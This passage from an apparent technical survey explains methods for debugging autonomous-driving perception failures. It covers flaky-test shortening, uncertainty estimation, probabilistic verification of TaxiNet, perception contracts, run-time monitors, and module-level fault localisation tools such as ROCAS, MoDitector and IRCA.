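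Two statistical tests help determine whether the original and shortened tests produce the same failure. Fisher's exact test compares how often each one fails. Suppose the original fails in 9 of 30 runs and the shortened test never fails in 30. If both had the same underlying failure rate, all nine failures would occur in the original's runs only about once in a thousand times. With 3 failures in 10 runs against none in 10, the probability would be about one in ten, which is too high to justify a decision. The Mann-Whitney test then compares measurements of the failures to check that the shortened test has not triggered a different failure.

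In this second check, the algorithm treats two sets of failures as alike when the test finds no significant difference, but with few failures the test can easily miss a real difference.

This algorithm only moves the start of the test later, so unlike the original by Zeller and his colleagues, it cannot remove an irrelevant passenger from the middle. Because of this restriction, a day with several thousand passengers takes only about a dozen steps, although at 30 runs per step that is still around 360 simulations.

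The optimised version saves runs by trying each shortened test only once at first. If the failure falls in the right group and within 1.96 standard deviations of the average for earlier failures, the algorithm accepts the test provisionally and keeps shortening. If not, it runs the test 30 times before rejecting it. When it does reject a test, it goes back through the tests it had accepted until it finds one that holds up over 30 runs. It also checks the final result over 30 runs, so that a single misleading run early on cannot decide the outcome.

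The third version looks for a good starting point. In the lift system, all the lifts sometimes stand still at once, and some of these moments occur at about the same time in every run. The algorithm restarts the simulation from the last such moment before the failure. If the failure doesn't recur, it tries the moment before that, and then continues with the optimised version.

Valle and colleagues ran each version ten times on six full days of lift traffic, with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers, and on three rover tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The optimised version had a lower median running time than the basic one in all nine cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. It also shortened the tests more, significantly so in five cases. The gains were largest when the failure came late in a long test, because there was more to remove.

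Starting from a standstill helped less. It produced a significantly shorter test on one day of lift traffic and a more reliable one on another, but on a third day it took about 43 minutes longer on average. It made no significant difference for the rover, which rarely stops at the same point in every run.

The shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. With the optimised version, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the rover's tracks and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that random delays have less time to change the outcome in a shorter test.

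The rover's results may also differ because the shortened test starts it at a position and heading recorded during an earlier run. Suppose the rover drifts too close to the edge before a bend in three runs out of ten, and leaves the track each time it does. A test that starts at the edge would then fail almost every time, although the original fails in only 30% of runs. Such a test is useful for studying the last few metres, but the algorithm has removed the part that contains the cause of the drift.

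In either case, the engineer has a shorter stretch of track and far fewer camera images to examine. Delta debugging does not show whether the network misread one of those images or a correct command arrived too late because a message was delayed.

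## Modelling the network by its error rates

An engineer can also accept that a perception network makes mistakes and analyse the system around it to find out how often those mistakes, whatever their cause, lead to an accident. This approach deals directly with predictive uncertainty, which is probably what Feng and colleagues meant by "inherent uncertainty".

### Noise, ignorance and calibration

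Researchers usually divide predictive uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data. If thick fog hides a traffic light, the image does not contain the light's colour, and training cannot recover it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. A network trained without images of red trucks at odd angles may misread one even in a clear picture. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) explain that retraining can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction therefore matters to an engineer deciding whether to collect more images.

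A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event occurs. If `brake_model` is calibrated, about 200 of every 1,000 images that it rates at 0.2 contain a red light that applies to the car. An engineer could then choose the braking threshold by comparing the harm from each kind of error. If p is the probability of a red light, the car should brake when p × (harm of running the light) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of a needless stop). LAV's threshold of 0.1 is right if running a red light is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, while the threshold of 0.5 in the ROCAS example would be right only if the two were equally bad.

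Calibration describes averages, however. A network can be calibrated over all its images and still return 0.2 for every red truck. A network that returned the overall share of red lights for every image would also be calibrated, but it would be useless.

### Ensembles and dropout

Many networks give no probability. DAVE-2, for example, returns a steering angle with no indication of how reliable it is. One remedy is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their average output is the answer, and the variance of their outputs is the measure of uncertainty. Five networks that steer 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees have an average of 2 and a variance of 0.4. If they steer −8, 2, 10, 0 and 6 degrees, the average is still 2 but the variance is 36.8.

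Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times and measure how much the answers vary. Because the output is deliberately random, anyone replaying a failure must also reproduce the random choices.

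Both methods measure disagreement, so, like DeepXplore's comparisons, they miss mistakes that all the networks share. Dropout samples all vary a single set of weights, so they probably share mistakes even more often than the members of an ensemble do. Either method can also overlook aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the drivers in the training data turned left at a fork half the time and right the other half. Networks trained to predict a single angle may all predict the average, which is straight ahead, and so agree closely despite the uncertainty.

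### Checking a taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The researchers wanted to find the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the line, or turn more than 35 degrees away from the line's direction.

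Their method has four steps:

1. They divide the possible positions into five ranges (centre, two on the left and two on the right) and the headings into three (straight, left and right).
2. They run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it mistakes each range for another. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.
3. They replace the camera and the network with a random choice that follows these frequencies. The controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement remain ordinary rules.
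4. They give the combined model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability of reaching an error state within a chosen number of steps.

These are TaxiNet's error rates for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

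The combined model is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A short case can be worked out by hand from the published error rates. The aircraft starts on the centre line with a straight heading. The controller has a 26.6% chance of wrongly turning right, usually because TaxiNet has estimated a left heading. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing further right. It has a 19.9% chance of going straight on instead of turning back, which takes it to the outer range, and then a 17.2% chance of going straight on again and leaving the taxiway. The probability of all three errors is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. Drifting off to the left adds less than 0.0001, so the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three steps about 0.9% of the time.

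The size of the network does not affect this calculation, because the model uses only the table. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to analyse 30 steps.

The model can also help with debugging, because an engineer can change one error rate and recalculate the risk. If TaxiNet correctly recognised every straight heading it now mistakes for a left one, the three-step risk would fall from 0.91% to 0.04%. The engineer would know which kind of mistake to work on first, but not which weights produce it.

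Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules describing neuron values that tend to accompany wrong estimates. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another, giving up after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 18% of the test images and raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76%. With the guard's error rates, the three-step risk falls to 0.4%.

### Errors that come together

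Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent once the aircraft's state is known. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and their model draws a new error at every step. On a real taxiway, low sun may degrade several consecutive images, so their errors may not be independent.

Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.1³ = 0.001. But suppose instead that one vehicle in a hundred is an unusual truck that the detector never recognises, and that it misses other vehicles independently in 9.1% of frames. The overall miss rate is still one in ten, so the table of error rates is the same, but the probability of three misses in a row is now 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 0.011, which is about eleven times as high.

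The gap widens greatly over longer sequences. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 in a row is 10⁻¹⁴, which a safety analyst would dismiss. With the odd trucks, it is about 0.01. The model of TaxiNet's guard has the same weakness. In that model, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, but ten images taken in the same bad light could easily all be rejected.

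Whether it is reasonable to assume that errors are independent from frame to frame depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception software, treats position errors caused by rain as independent. Errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface are not independent, because the surface is still there in the next frame.

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models this persistence by giving each object a hidden property, "detectable" or not, which can change between frames with some probability. In a simplified version, suppose the detector has a 70% chance of missing an object it missed in the previous frame. With the same overall miss rate of one in ten, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. In the driving simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision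 Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. A safety analysis therefore needs the length of the gaps as well as the error rate.

Another remedy is to make a separate table for each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network gets the heading right in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The table below gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line in 40 steps, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

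| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all images, as if the light could change at random at every step. It gives a risk of 31%, which is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Using a separate table for each condition corrects this, but only for conditions someone has thought of. Within each condition, the model still draws every error independently, so an odd truck would cause the same problem as before.

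The error rates are only estimates. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each one with a range. They studied a simulated car in CARLA that brakes when YOLO11, an object detector, recognises a stationary car ahead. They grouped the images by distance, calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each group, and widened it because the rate also changes within a group. The car crashed in 330 of 500 test drives. Whatever the size of the groups, this method gave a range of safety probabilities that contained the measured value, while the range from a model with a single detection rate per group never did.

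Wider ranges do not account for errors that occur together. The confidence intervals treat 181,000 images from 500 drives as independent samples. If images from the same drive tend to fail together, the intervals are too narrow. The obstacle was also always a red Toyota Prius, so the data could not show whether the detector always misses some other type of vehicle.

Error rates measured in one environment may also be wrong in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use data from the new environment to estimate the probability that its error rates fall within the ranges estimated for the old one. The result is a two-part guarantee, such as a 90% probability that at least 95% of runs are safe. They tested the method on a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car climbing a hill, both much simpler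 than driving in traffic.

### Perception contracts

Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues take a different approach, which does not need error probabilities. They work out how large a perception error the controller can tolerate and then check whether the network stays within that limit. The limit is called a perception contract. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it, a contract M assigns a set of outputs, M(x), to every true state x of the vehicle. It has to satisfy two conditions:

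- In the chosen environments, the network's output in state x always belongs to M(x).
- If the controller always receives an output from M(x), the vehicle never leaves a given set of safe states.

Suppose a car is d metres from the middle of its lane, and the network estimates this distance as d + e, where e is the error. At each step, the controller corrects half of the estimated distance, so the new distance is

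d − ½(d + e) = ½d − ½e.

If d and e are both between −1 and 1, so is the new distance. A contract that limits the error to one metre therefore keeps the car within a metre of the middle. This holds even if the error is the same at every step, so the proof does not require errors at different steps to be independent.

The network must still meet the contract, which engineers can check only on a sample of images, so the first condition is never completely certain. Watson and colleagues add that a contract does not show how dangerous the system becomes if the network violates it. A table of error rates gives a probability of failure even for a poor network, whereas a contract gives no guarantee for one that sometimes exceeds the limit. Contracts also suit measurements such as lane position better than object detection, because a missed pedestrian is not a small numerical error.

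For debugging, a contract provides an oracle for individual outputs, which perception usually lacks. In a simulator that records the true state, an engineer can search thousands of outputs for those that violated the contract. If none did, and the models of the controller and vehicle are accurate, the perception errors cannot have caused the failure.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses contracts in this way to study an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Its algorithm builds the contract from data and refines it according to the safety requirement. The algorithm can also identify conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

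A vehicle on the road has no access to its true state, so it cannot check a contract directly. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead uses a learned function that takes the perceived value and estimates how wrong it may be. The controller then allows for that error. The function's estimates may also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

### Warnings during a drive

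A run-time monitor calculates an uncertainty score while the car is driving and warns when the score exceeds a threshold. Grewal and colleagues tested whether such warnings come before failures. They used 265 recorded failures of DAVE-2 steering networks in a simulator. In most of them, the car left the road. Some of the drives were in rain, fog, snow or darkness, and others were in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks. They set the threshold from scores on normal sunny drives and looked for warnings one, two and three seconds before each failure.

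The table gives the averages over all conditions and warning times. SelfOracle, an older monitor, looks for images that a separate network reconstructs poorly. ThirdEye uses maps of the parts of the image that most influence the steering.

| Monitor | Failures with a warning | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
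| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 samples | 92% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |

The five-network ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image, so computing time need not rule out the method for small networks. The 50-network ensemble still gave a warning three seconds before the failure in 84% of cases.

These are good results, but the test conditions were favourable. The cars only had to stay on a track without traffic, and false alarms were counted on normal sunny drives, where unnecessary warnings are least likely. The ensembles also scored images recorded while other networks were driving. For the faulty networks, a high score may therefore reflect an unusual view of the road as the car drifted towards the edge rather than uncertainty in the network that was steering.

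Later studies of harder driving tasks report weaker results. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) examine a network that plans a path directly from sensor data by scoring 8,192 possible paths. Their uncertainty measure groups a sample of the paths into five directions and is high when the scores are spread evenly across those directions. The planner failed in 15.6% of the test frames, and the measure flagged 62.8% of those failures. The published accuracy of 73.6% implies that it also flagged about 24% of the other frames, so only about a third of its warnings were correct. Replacing the planned path with a cautious one after each warning made the car safer but reduced its progress score from 86.5 to 8.2.

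Sima and colleagues adjust the network's weights during the drive to reduce the uncertainty, which improved the overall driving score from 90.3 to 92.6. Changing the weights would make debugging harder, though, because an engineer would need to know the weights at the moment of failure as well as the image.

Monitors can also learn to predict collisions from the messages between modules instead of using the network's uncertainty. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) test this on Apollo with its perception module running. Their monitor estimates whether the car will crash within three seconds. When they set the threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of safe frames, it flagged 56% of the dangerous frames on a motorway and 75% at a junction, compared with 11% and 23% for a monitor modelled on SelfOracle. With a limit of 1%, their monitor's figures fell to 32% and 48%.

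The EvoEye monitor checks 20 frames a second, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame produces many false warnings. Before a final round of training, it gave at least one warning in each of the 25 motorway drives that ended in a collision, but its published precision implies that it also did so in 42 of the 50 safe drives.

A warning helps an engineer narrow down when a problem occurred. If an uncertainty score had risen as LAV approached the red truck, an engineer could have started with those 20 or so frames instead of all 600. The score would not show why those frames were difficult. The cause might be a gap in the training data, glare on the lens, or an unusual view after another module had steered the car off course.

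A low uncertainty score is also weak evidence that the network was right. Grewal and colleagues note that neural networks often make wrong predictions with high confidence, especially in complex surroundings such as traffic. Sima and colleagues show a planner so confident in a bad path that adjusting its weights did not change its choice. An engineer who examined only the frames with high uncertainty would miss errors like this one.

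## Finding the responsible module by replaying and altering the accident

A high uncertainty score does not show that the network caused the accident. To test whether it did, an engineer can replay the accident with one thing changed and see whether it still happens, as RVPlayer does for drones. Most methods of this kind work on the messages between modules, which a tool can compare or replace.

Feng and colleagues built ROCAS to find which object in the scene triggered a collision or an unexpected stop and which parameter was misconfigured. Apollo alone has 1,114 parameters that could be responsible, including speed thresholds and safety distances.

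### Changing the scene

While the car drives, ROCAS records its GPS position and the boxes that the driving system draws around other road users. It converts these into the simulator's coordinates and replays the last 30 seconds before the accident. If the boxes come from the car's own perception module, a pedestrian the network missed will also be missing from the replay. Similarly, RVPlayer's replay will be missing any obstacle that the drone never recorded.

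ROCAS then changes the scene but not the driving software. It can alter a vehicle's speed, position, direction, colour or model, remove a building, switch a traffic light or clear the fog. A genetic algorithm searches for a change that prevents the accident. It selects for changes that are few and small and that leave the paths of the road users largely unchanged. Without the last criterion, it could prevent most collisions by making all the other cars stand still.

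The algorithm also favours objects that are close to the car and in front of it. It scores each changed object as

K / distance + cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the object and the car's direction of travel, and K sets how much distance matters. If K is 10 metres, a truck 10 metres straight ahead scores 2, while a truck 20 metres behind scores −0.5.

Removing the red truck from the roundabout prevented one accident. In another, Apollo hit a car moving at 0.98 metres per second but did not hit it when the car moved at 1.2. Each altered drive serves as a reference because it closely resembles the original but ends safely.

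### Comparing the messages

To decide which module to investigate, ROCAS compares the messages in the accident run with those in the reference run. It treats each message as a tree, in which a part may contain smaller parts, and calculates a message difference ratio as follows:

- Two single values have a ratio of 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not.
- Two parts with different numbers of items have a ratio of 1.
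- Two parts with the same number of items have the average ratio of their corresponding items.

Suppose a planning message contains a lane number and two points on the planned path. In the accident run, the lane is 3 and the points are (0, 10) and (0, 20). The reference run differs only in the second point, which is (1, 20). That point has a ratio of ½ because one of its two coordinates differs. The path has a ratio of ¼, the average of 0 for the first point and ½ for the second. The whole message has a ratio of ⅛, the average of 0 for the lane and ¼ for the path.

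The ratio doesn't measure the size of a difference. It would still be ⅛ whether the second point had moved by a millimetre or by ten metres. If the planner had added a third point to the path, the ratio would rise to ½ even if the car drove exactly the same way. Two runs with the same set-up therefore constantly differ, and ROCAS has to separate the meaningful differences from the rest.

It does so with an algorithm called PELT, which finds the moments when a series of numbers shifts to a new level. The first few seconds of the two runs should be similar, so they show how much a channel normally varies. These are the results for the slow-moving car, which Apollo hit after about 7.1 seconds:

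| Channel | Ratio before the shift | Ratio after | Time of first shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | – | – | none |
| Prediction | 28.9% | 30.7% | 4.5 s |
| Planning | 12.8% | 17.4% | 7.0 s |
| Control | 14.5% | 18.3% | 7.1 s |
| Chassis (the car's reports on its own state) | 4.3% | 9.6% | 1.5 s |

ROCAS starts from the control channel and works backwards through the modules that supplied it with data. It follows a link only if the earlier channel shifted no more than three seconds before the later one. The chassis shifted 5.6 seconds before control, so ROCAS ignores it. Planning shifted 0.1 seconds before control, and prediction shifted 2.5 seconds before planning. Prediction is the earliest module ROCAS can reach this way, so it becomes the suspect.

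This answer was correct, but the margin was small. The prediction channel rose by less than two percentage points from a background of almost 29%. If it had shifted before 4.0 seconds instead of at 4.5, the gap between the prediction and planning shifts would have exceeded the three-second limit, and ROCAS would have identified planning as the responsible module. Feng and colleagues chose three seconds because it is a common reaction time in driving, but an early prediction error may not affect the plan until much later.

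### Changing a parameter

In the last phase, ROCAS restores the original scene and changes the suspect module's parameters. Another genetic algorithm searches for the smallest change that prevents the accident while keeping the car's earlier path nearly the same. The algorithm changes several parameters at a time because most are irrelevant to any given accident.

For the slow-moving car, it lowered a parameter called `still_obstacle_speed_threshold` from 0.99 to 0.5. Apollo had treated anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary, and the other car was moving at 0.98. The prediction module may contain neural networks, but this accident came from comparing a speed with a fixed number, as a bug in a handwritten program could.

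Feng and colleagues collected 184 accidents that earlier studies had found in simulators. They dropped those that only made the journey less efficient or that nobody could provoke by arranging the traffic. The remaining 144 fell into 12 types:

| Type | Cases | Accident | Change to the scene | Module | Change to a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 37 | Apollo treats a slow car as stationary | Car faster | Prediction | Speed threshold, 0.99 to 0.5 |
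| A2 | 3 | Apollo stops although it has room to pass two vehicles | Vehicle moved 5 cm | Planning | Sideways margin, 0.6 to 0.2 |
| A3 | 3 | Apollo turns left into an oncoming truck | Truck turned and moved | Planning | Minimum overtaking distance, 10 to 40 |
| A4 | 43 | Apollo fails to yield to a turning car | Car slower | Planning | Yield distance, 5 to 2 |
| A5 | 36 | Apollo wavers between overtaking and yielding | Car moved 0.7 m | Planning | Overtaking time margin, 3 to 2 |
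| A6 | 2 | Apollo hits a truck drifting on a wet road | Truck turned 10° | Planning | Safety margin, 0.1 to 1.0 |
| A7 | 4 | Apollo and another vehicle collide side-on or from behind | Car moved 0.5 m | Perception | None found |
| A8 | 3 | LAV hits a kerb or plants | Building removed | Perception | None found |
| A9 | 5 | LAV stops for a red truck | Truck removed | Perception | Braking threshold, 0.1 to 0.2 |
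| A10 | 2 | LAV stops for the wrong traffic light | Light turned green | Perception | Braking threshold, 0.1 to 0.9 |
| A11 | 2 | LAV turns right into a wide truck | Truck turned 7° | Planning | Distance threshold, 2.5 to 3.5 |
| A12 | 4 | LAV brakes after mispredicting a cyclist's path | Cyclist stopped | Prediction | Distance threshold, 1.0 to 0.5 |

ROCAS found a parameter for ten types, which include 137 of the 144 cases. Three types make up 116 of those cases, so the results depend heavily on a few recurring problems in Apollo. The parameter belonged to the perception module in only seven cases, all in LAV, and it was the same braking threshold each time.

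Restricting the search to one module reduced the number of parameters to try by an unweighted average of 85.8% across Apollo's four main modules. This average includes the control module, which has only 55 parameters and was not responsible for any of the accidents. For the planning module, where most of the Apollo accidents originated, the reduction was 80%, from 1,114 parameters to 222.

Without this restriction, a brute-force search failed to find any parameter within 12 hours. Even with it, the parameter search took up 76% of ROCAS's running time. But brute force is a weak baseline. Planning was the right module in 89 of the 137 cases, so an engineer who always searched it first would have chosen correctly about two-thirds of the time without comparing any messages.

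The parameter that prevents the accident when changed is sometimes only a clue to a different fault. In A6, a wider safety margin prevented the collision with the drifting truck, but Feng and colleagues noticed that Apollo should have avoided the truck even with no margin. They read the code that used the parameter and found that it calculated the truck's direction from the path it was following. On the wet road, the truck was facing another way, so Apollo's box for it was in the wrong place. After they changed the code to use the direction the truck was facing, Apollo stopped in time. The wider margin would have hidden this bug and might have caused needless stops elsewhere.

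No parameter could help with accident types A7 and A8. Apollo has no feature for avoiding vehicles that approach from the side or behind, and LAV strayed off the road when no route to its destination existed. Yet the message comparison identified perception as the responsible module in both types. Even a perfect perception module should give different outputs for different scenes, so a difference between the two runs does not show that it made a mistake.

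### Does a higher threshold solve the problem?

The repairs in A9 and A10 leave the network's behavior unchanged. The red truck still produces a probability of about 0.2, and only the way the rest of the system responds to that probability has changed. ROCAS cannot recommend changing the network because it searches configuration parameters, not network weights. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that ROCAS can help adjust a setting but does not fix the underlying problem.

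They did check whether the new settings caused other accidents. They made 200 test cases by slightly changing the original drives, and the vehicle completed the drive more often with each new setting than with the old one. This is useful evidence for a parameter such as the yield distance, where a bad value would probably cause trouble in similar traffic.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence for the braking threshold. In the A9 and A10 drives, LAV failed by stopping when no red light applied to it. Small changes to these drives are unlikely to put a relevant red light in the car's path, so a system can do better on the tests mostly by braking less. With a threshold of 1, this network could never make LAV brake, yet LAV might pass the tests just as well.

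A better test would use drives in which the car should stop at a light, including lights partly hidden or far away, and count how many of them the network rates below the new threshold. Setting the threshold to 0.9 was the smallest change ROCAS found that prevented the accident. But if the network's probabilities are calibrated, that threshold makes sense only if a needless stop is nine times as harmful as running a red light, and few people would accept that.

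### Replacing an output with the true value

Wan and colleagues correct the modules' outputs while leaving the scene and the parameters unchanged. A simulator has data on where every object is and how it will move, so it can supply the output that a perfect perception or prediction module would have produced. It can also supply the car's true position and replace the control module by moving the car exactly along the planned path.

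Planning is harder to replace because nobody has a perfect planner. The tool therefore tests planning by elimination:

1. It replaces the outputs of all the other modules with correct ones and reruns the drive. If the car still fails, planning is responsible.
2. If the car now drives safely, the tool restores the original modules and replaces perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time. It names the first module whose replacement prevents the failure.
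3. Within that module, it uses binary search to find the last moment at which correct outputs would still have prevented the failure. For planning, it looks for the first plan that breaks a driving rule.

In *Demo*, Wan, Huai and colleagues illustrate the first step with a car that stops permanently because of two obstacles beside the road. The car stays stopped even when every module except planning is perfect, so the fault must be in planning. ROCAS classifies this Apollo problem as A2. Both methods identify the same parameter, `obstacle_lat_buffer`, which sets how much space the car leaves beside an obstacle. ROCAS found it by changing parameters, while Wan and colleagues compared the code that ran in a good and a bad planning call.

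The tests covered eight real Apollo bugs and about 40 faults inserted by the researchers. The tool identified the right module every time and the right message in all but one case. Each diagnosis took at most 21 minutes, and planning bugs took two to four minutes because they needed only the first step. By comparison, an experienced researcher on the team often needed half a day or more to understand one drive. But only one of the eight real bugs was in perception, so most of the evidence about perception comes from inserted errors such as a missing object or a wrong distance.

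This method suits neural networks well because it works as long as the simulator can supply the correct output, even if no one can explain the network's error or interpret its decision boundary. The message it identifies is also useful for retraining, since the engineer gets an image with its correct label.

For the red truck, this method would probably attribute the failure to LAV's perception, whereas ROCAS attributes it to the threshold. With a correct output from `brake_model`, the probability would be zero and the car would drive on. Both answers satisfy Zeller's test for a cause, because correcting the output or changing the threshold makes the failure disappear. An engineer can change the threshold in a minute, but distinguishing a truck from a traffic light requires a better network.

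Chance differences between reruns are a problem for any method of this kind. The vehicle never reaches exactly the same place at the same time, so Wan and colleagues match messages by the car's approximate position, speed and acceleration. This matching does not help with crashes that recur only in some reruns, like many of those that Huai and colleagues studied in Apollo. If a planning bug causes such a crash, but the crash happens not to recur in the first step's rerun, the method would wrongly rule out planning. Wan and colleagues suggest repeating each rerun, which would make the diagnosis more reliable but slower.

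### The first abnormal module may be harmless

Checking every module against the truth and blaming the first one that was wrong is unreliable, because perception networks make small errors all the time and the rest of the system usually tolerates them. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors matter by taking 100 safe drives by Pylot, an open-source driving system, and adding random errors to the output of one module at a time.

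Resizing or shifting the boxes around detected objects by up to 10% caused failures in about 3% of the drives, and changes of up to 50% caused failures in 19%. Errors of up to 10 centimetres in predicted paths caused failures in about 1% of drives, and errors of up to a metre caused failures in 45%. So in most accidents, an engineer who looks far enough back will find an earlier perception error that made no difference.

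Engineers can also wrongly blame a module for errors it inherited. Suppose perception places a car one metre too far to the left. Prediction then shifts the car's whole future path by the same amount, and the planner steers into an apparent gap on the right. All three modules' outputs are wrong compared with the truth, but the error originated in perception. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) makes a similar point and looks for the module that best explains the failure.

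MoDitector deals with inherited errors by judging each module on the input it received:

- Perception must draw boxes that overlap well with the true ones, and nearby objects count for more.
- Prediction must match the objects' true paths after the tool has shifted those paths by perception's error.
- Planning must avoid the paths that prediction supplied, whether or not those were right.
- Control must bring the car to the position and speed that planning asked for.

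In the example, the tool shifts the other car's true path one metre to the left before checking the prediction module, so the module passes. MoDitector blames a module only if it was the only one to make an error in the last half second before a collision. MoDitector is mainly meant to generate such accidents so that developers can study each module's weaknesses. It found an average of 216.7 such accidents in three hours per test scenario, compared with 79 for the best of the other test generators.

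The perception rule, as the paper states it, is itself flawed. It scores each box by its overlap with the true box, reduces that score in proportion to the object's distance, and defines the error as 1 minus the average score. If the only object is a car at 60% of the maximum range, the error is therefore 0.6 even when the box is perfect, which is above the limit of 0.5. The average also seems to leave out objects that perception missed entirely.

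Wang, Cheng and colleagues checked the diagnoses by rerunning each accident with the blamed module corrected. This prevented 89% of the accidents blamed on perception, 89% of those blamed on prediction, and all of those blamed on planning or control. The planning and control results are weak evidence for the diagnoses, because the "correct" output for those modules was to brake immediately, and hard braking prevents many collisions whatever their cause. Rerunning the accidents without changes would also have shown how many would not have happened again, just by chance.

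### When several modules are at fault

MoDitector excludes accidents in which more than one module made an error, which are common. One older test generator produced 98 collisions on Pylot, and Wang, Cheng and colleagues could assign only 51 of them to a single module. For another generator, they could assign 75 of 265. In most of the remaining collisions, several modules had made errors before the crash.

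Wan and colleagues assume that only one module is faulty. They reason that because Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles without a human taking over, the chance of a particular bug causing trouble in any one mile is below 1 in 18,000, and two independent bugs would coincide less than once in 324 million miles. But the errors of different modules need not be independent. Heavy rain, for example, can both hide a pedestrian from the camera and lengthen the car's stopping distance. Perception errors are also far more common than human interventions because the other modules usually compensate for them, and accidents often happen when those modules fail to do so.

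A replacement test can fail in two ways when more than one module is at fault. If either of two errors is enough to cause the accident, correcting only one does not prevent it, so a tool that corrects one module at a time finds no cause. If the accident needs both errors, correcting either one prevents it. Wan and colleagues' tool would then identify whichever module it tried first as the cause, and it tries perception before prediction.

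In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found both patterns inside a single perception module. Autoware combines camera and lidar data in several parallel branches. In one reported failure, it did not detect a large vehicle ahead. A neural network that detects objects in lidar data had missed the vehicle. In a second branch, handwritten code grouped the lidar points wrongly, and a later step discarded the vehicle because a size limit for trucks was too low. Correcting either the network or both errors in the second branch would have prevented the failure.

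Their method, IRCA, searches for a complete set of corrections like these. It first records which parts of the perception module missed an object, detected one that wasn't there, or gave one the wrong label or position. Where branches meet, IRCA replaces the output of the shortest branch with the correct one. If the combined output is then right, that branch contains a sufficient repair and IRCA skips the others. If the combined output is still wrong, IRCA marks the step that combines the branches as faulty and moves on to the remaining branches.

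Within a branch, IRCA splits the steps into an earlier and a later half and corrects the whole earlier half. If the object is still missing, the later half must contain a fault. The earlier half may contain one too, so IRCA checks it separately. For this check it uses the earlier half's output, because a fault in the later half would hide any improvement in the final result.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested IRCA on seven groups of real Autoware faults, with 100 scenarios in each. IRCA found 95% of the faulty parts, and 96% of the parts it flagged were faulty. Wan and colleagues' older tool found only 56%, although 89% of the parts it flagged were faulty. With a single inserted fault, IRCA found 97.5% and the older tool 91%. With two faults inserted at once, IRCA found 90% of them and the older tool 43%. The older tool stops after one cause, so it could hardly find more than half.

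These scores count an answer as complete if it matches one sufficient repair. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues required answers to include every faulty part in every branch, IRCA's combined score for the camera and lidar system fell from 97% to 78%. The first score matters more to a developer who wants to fix one failure, but a developer who wants the branches to back each other up needs to find every fault.

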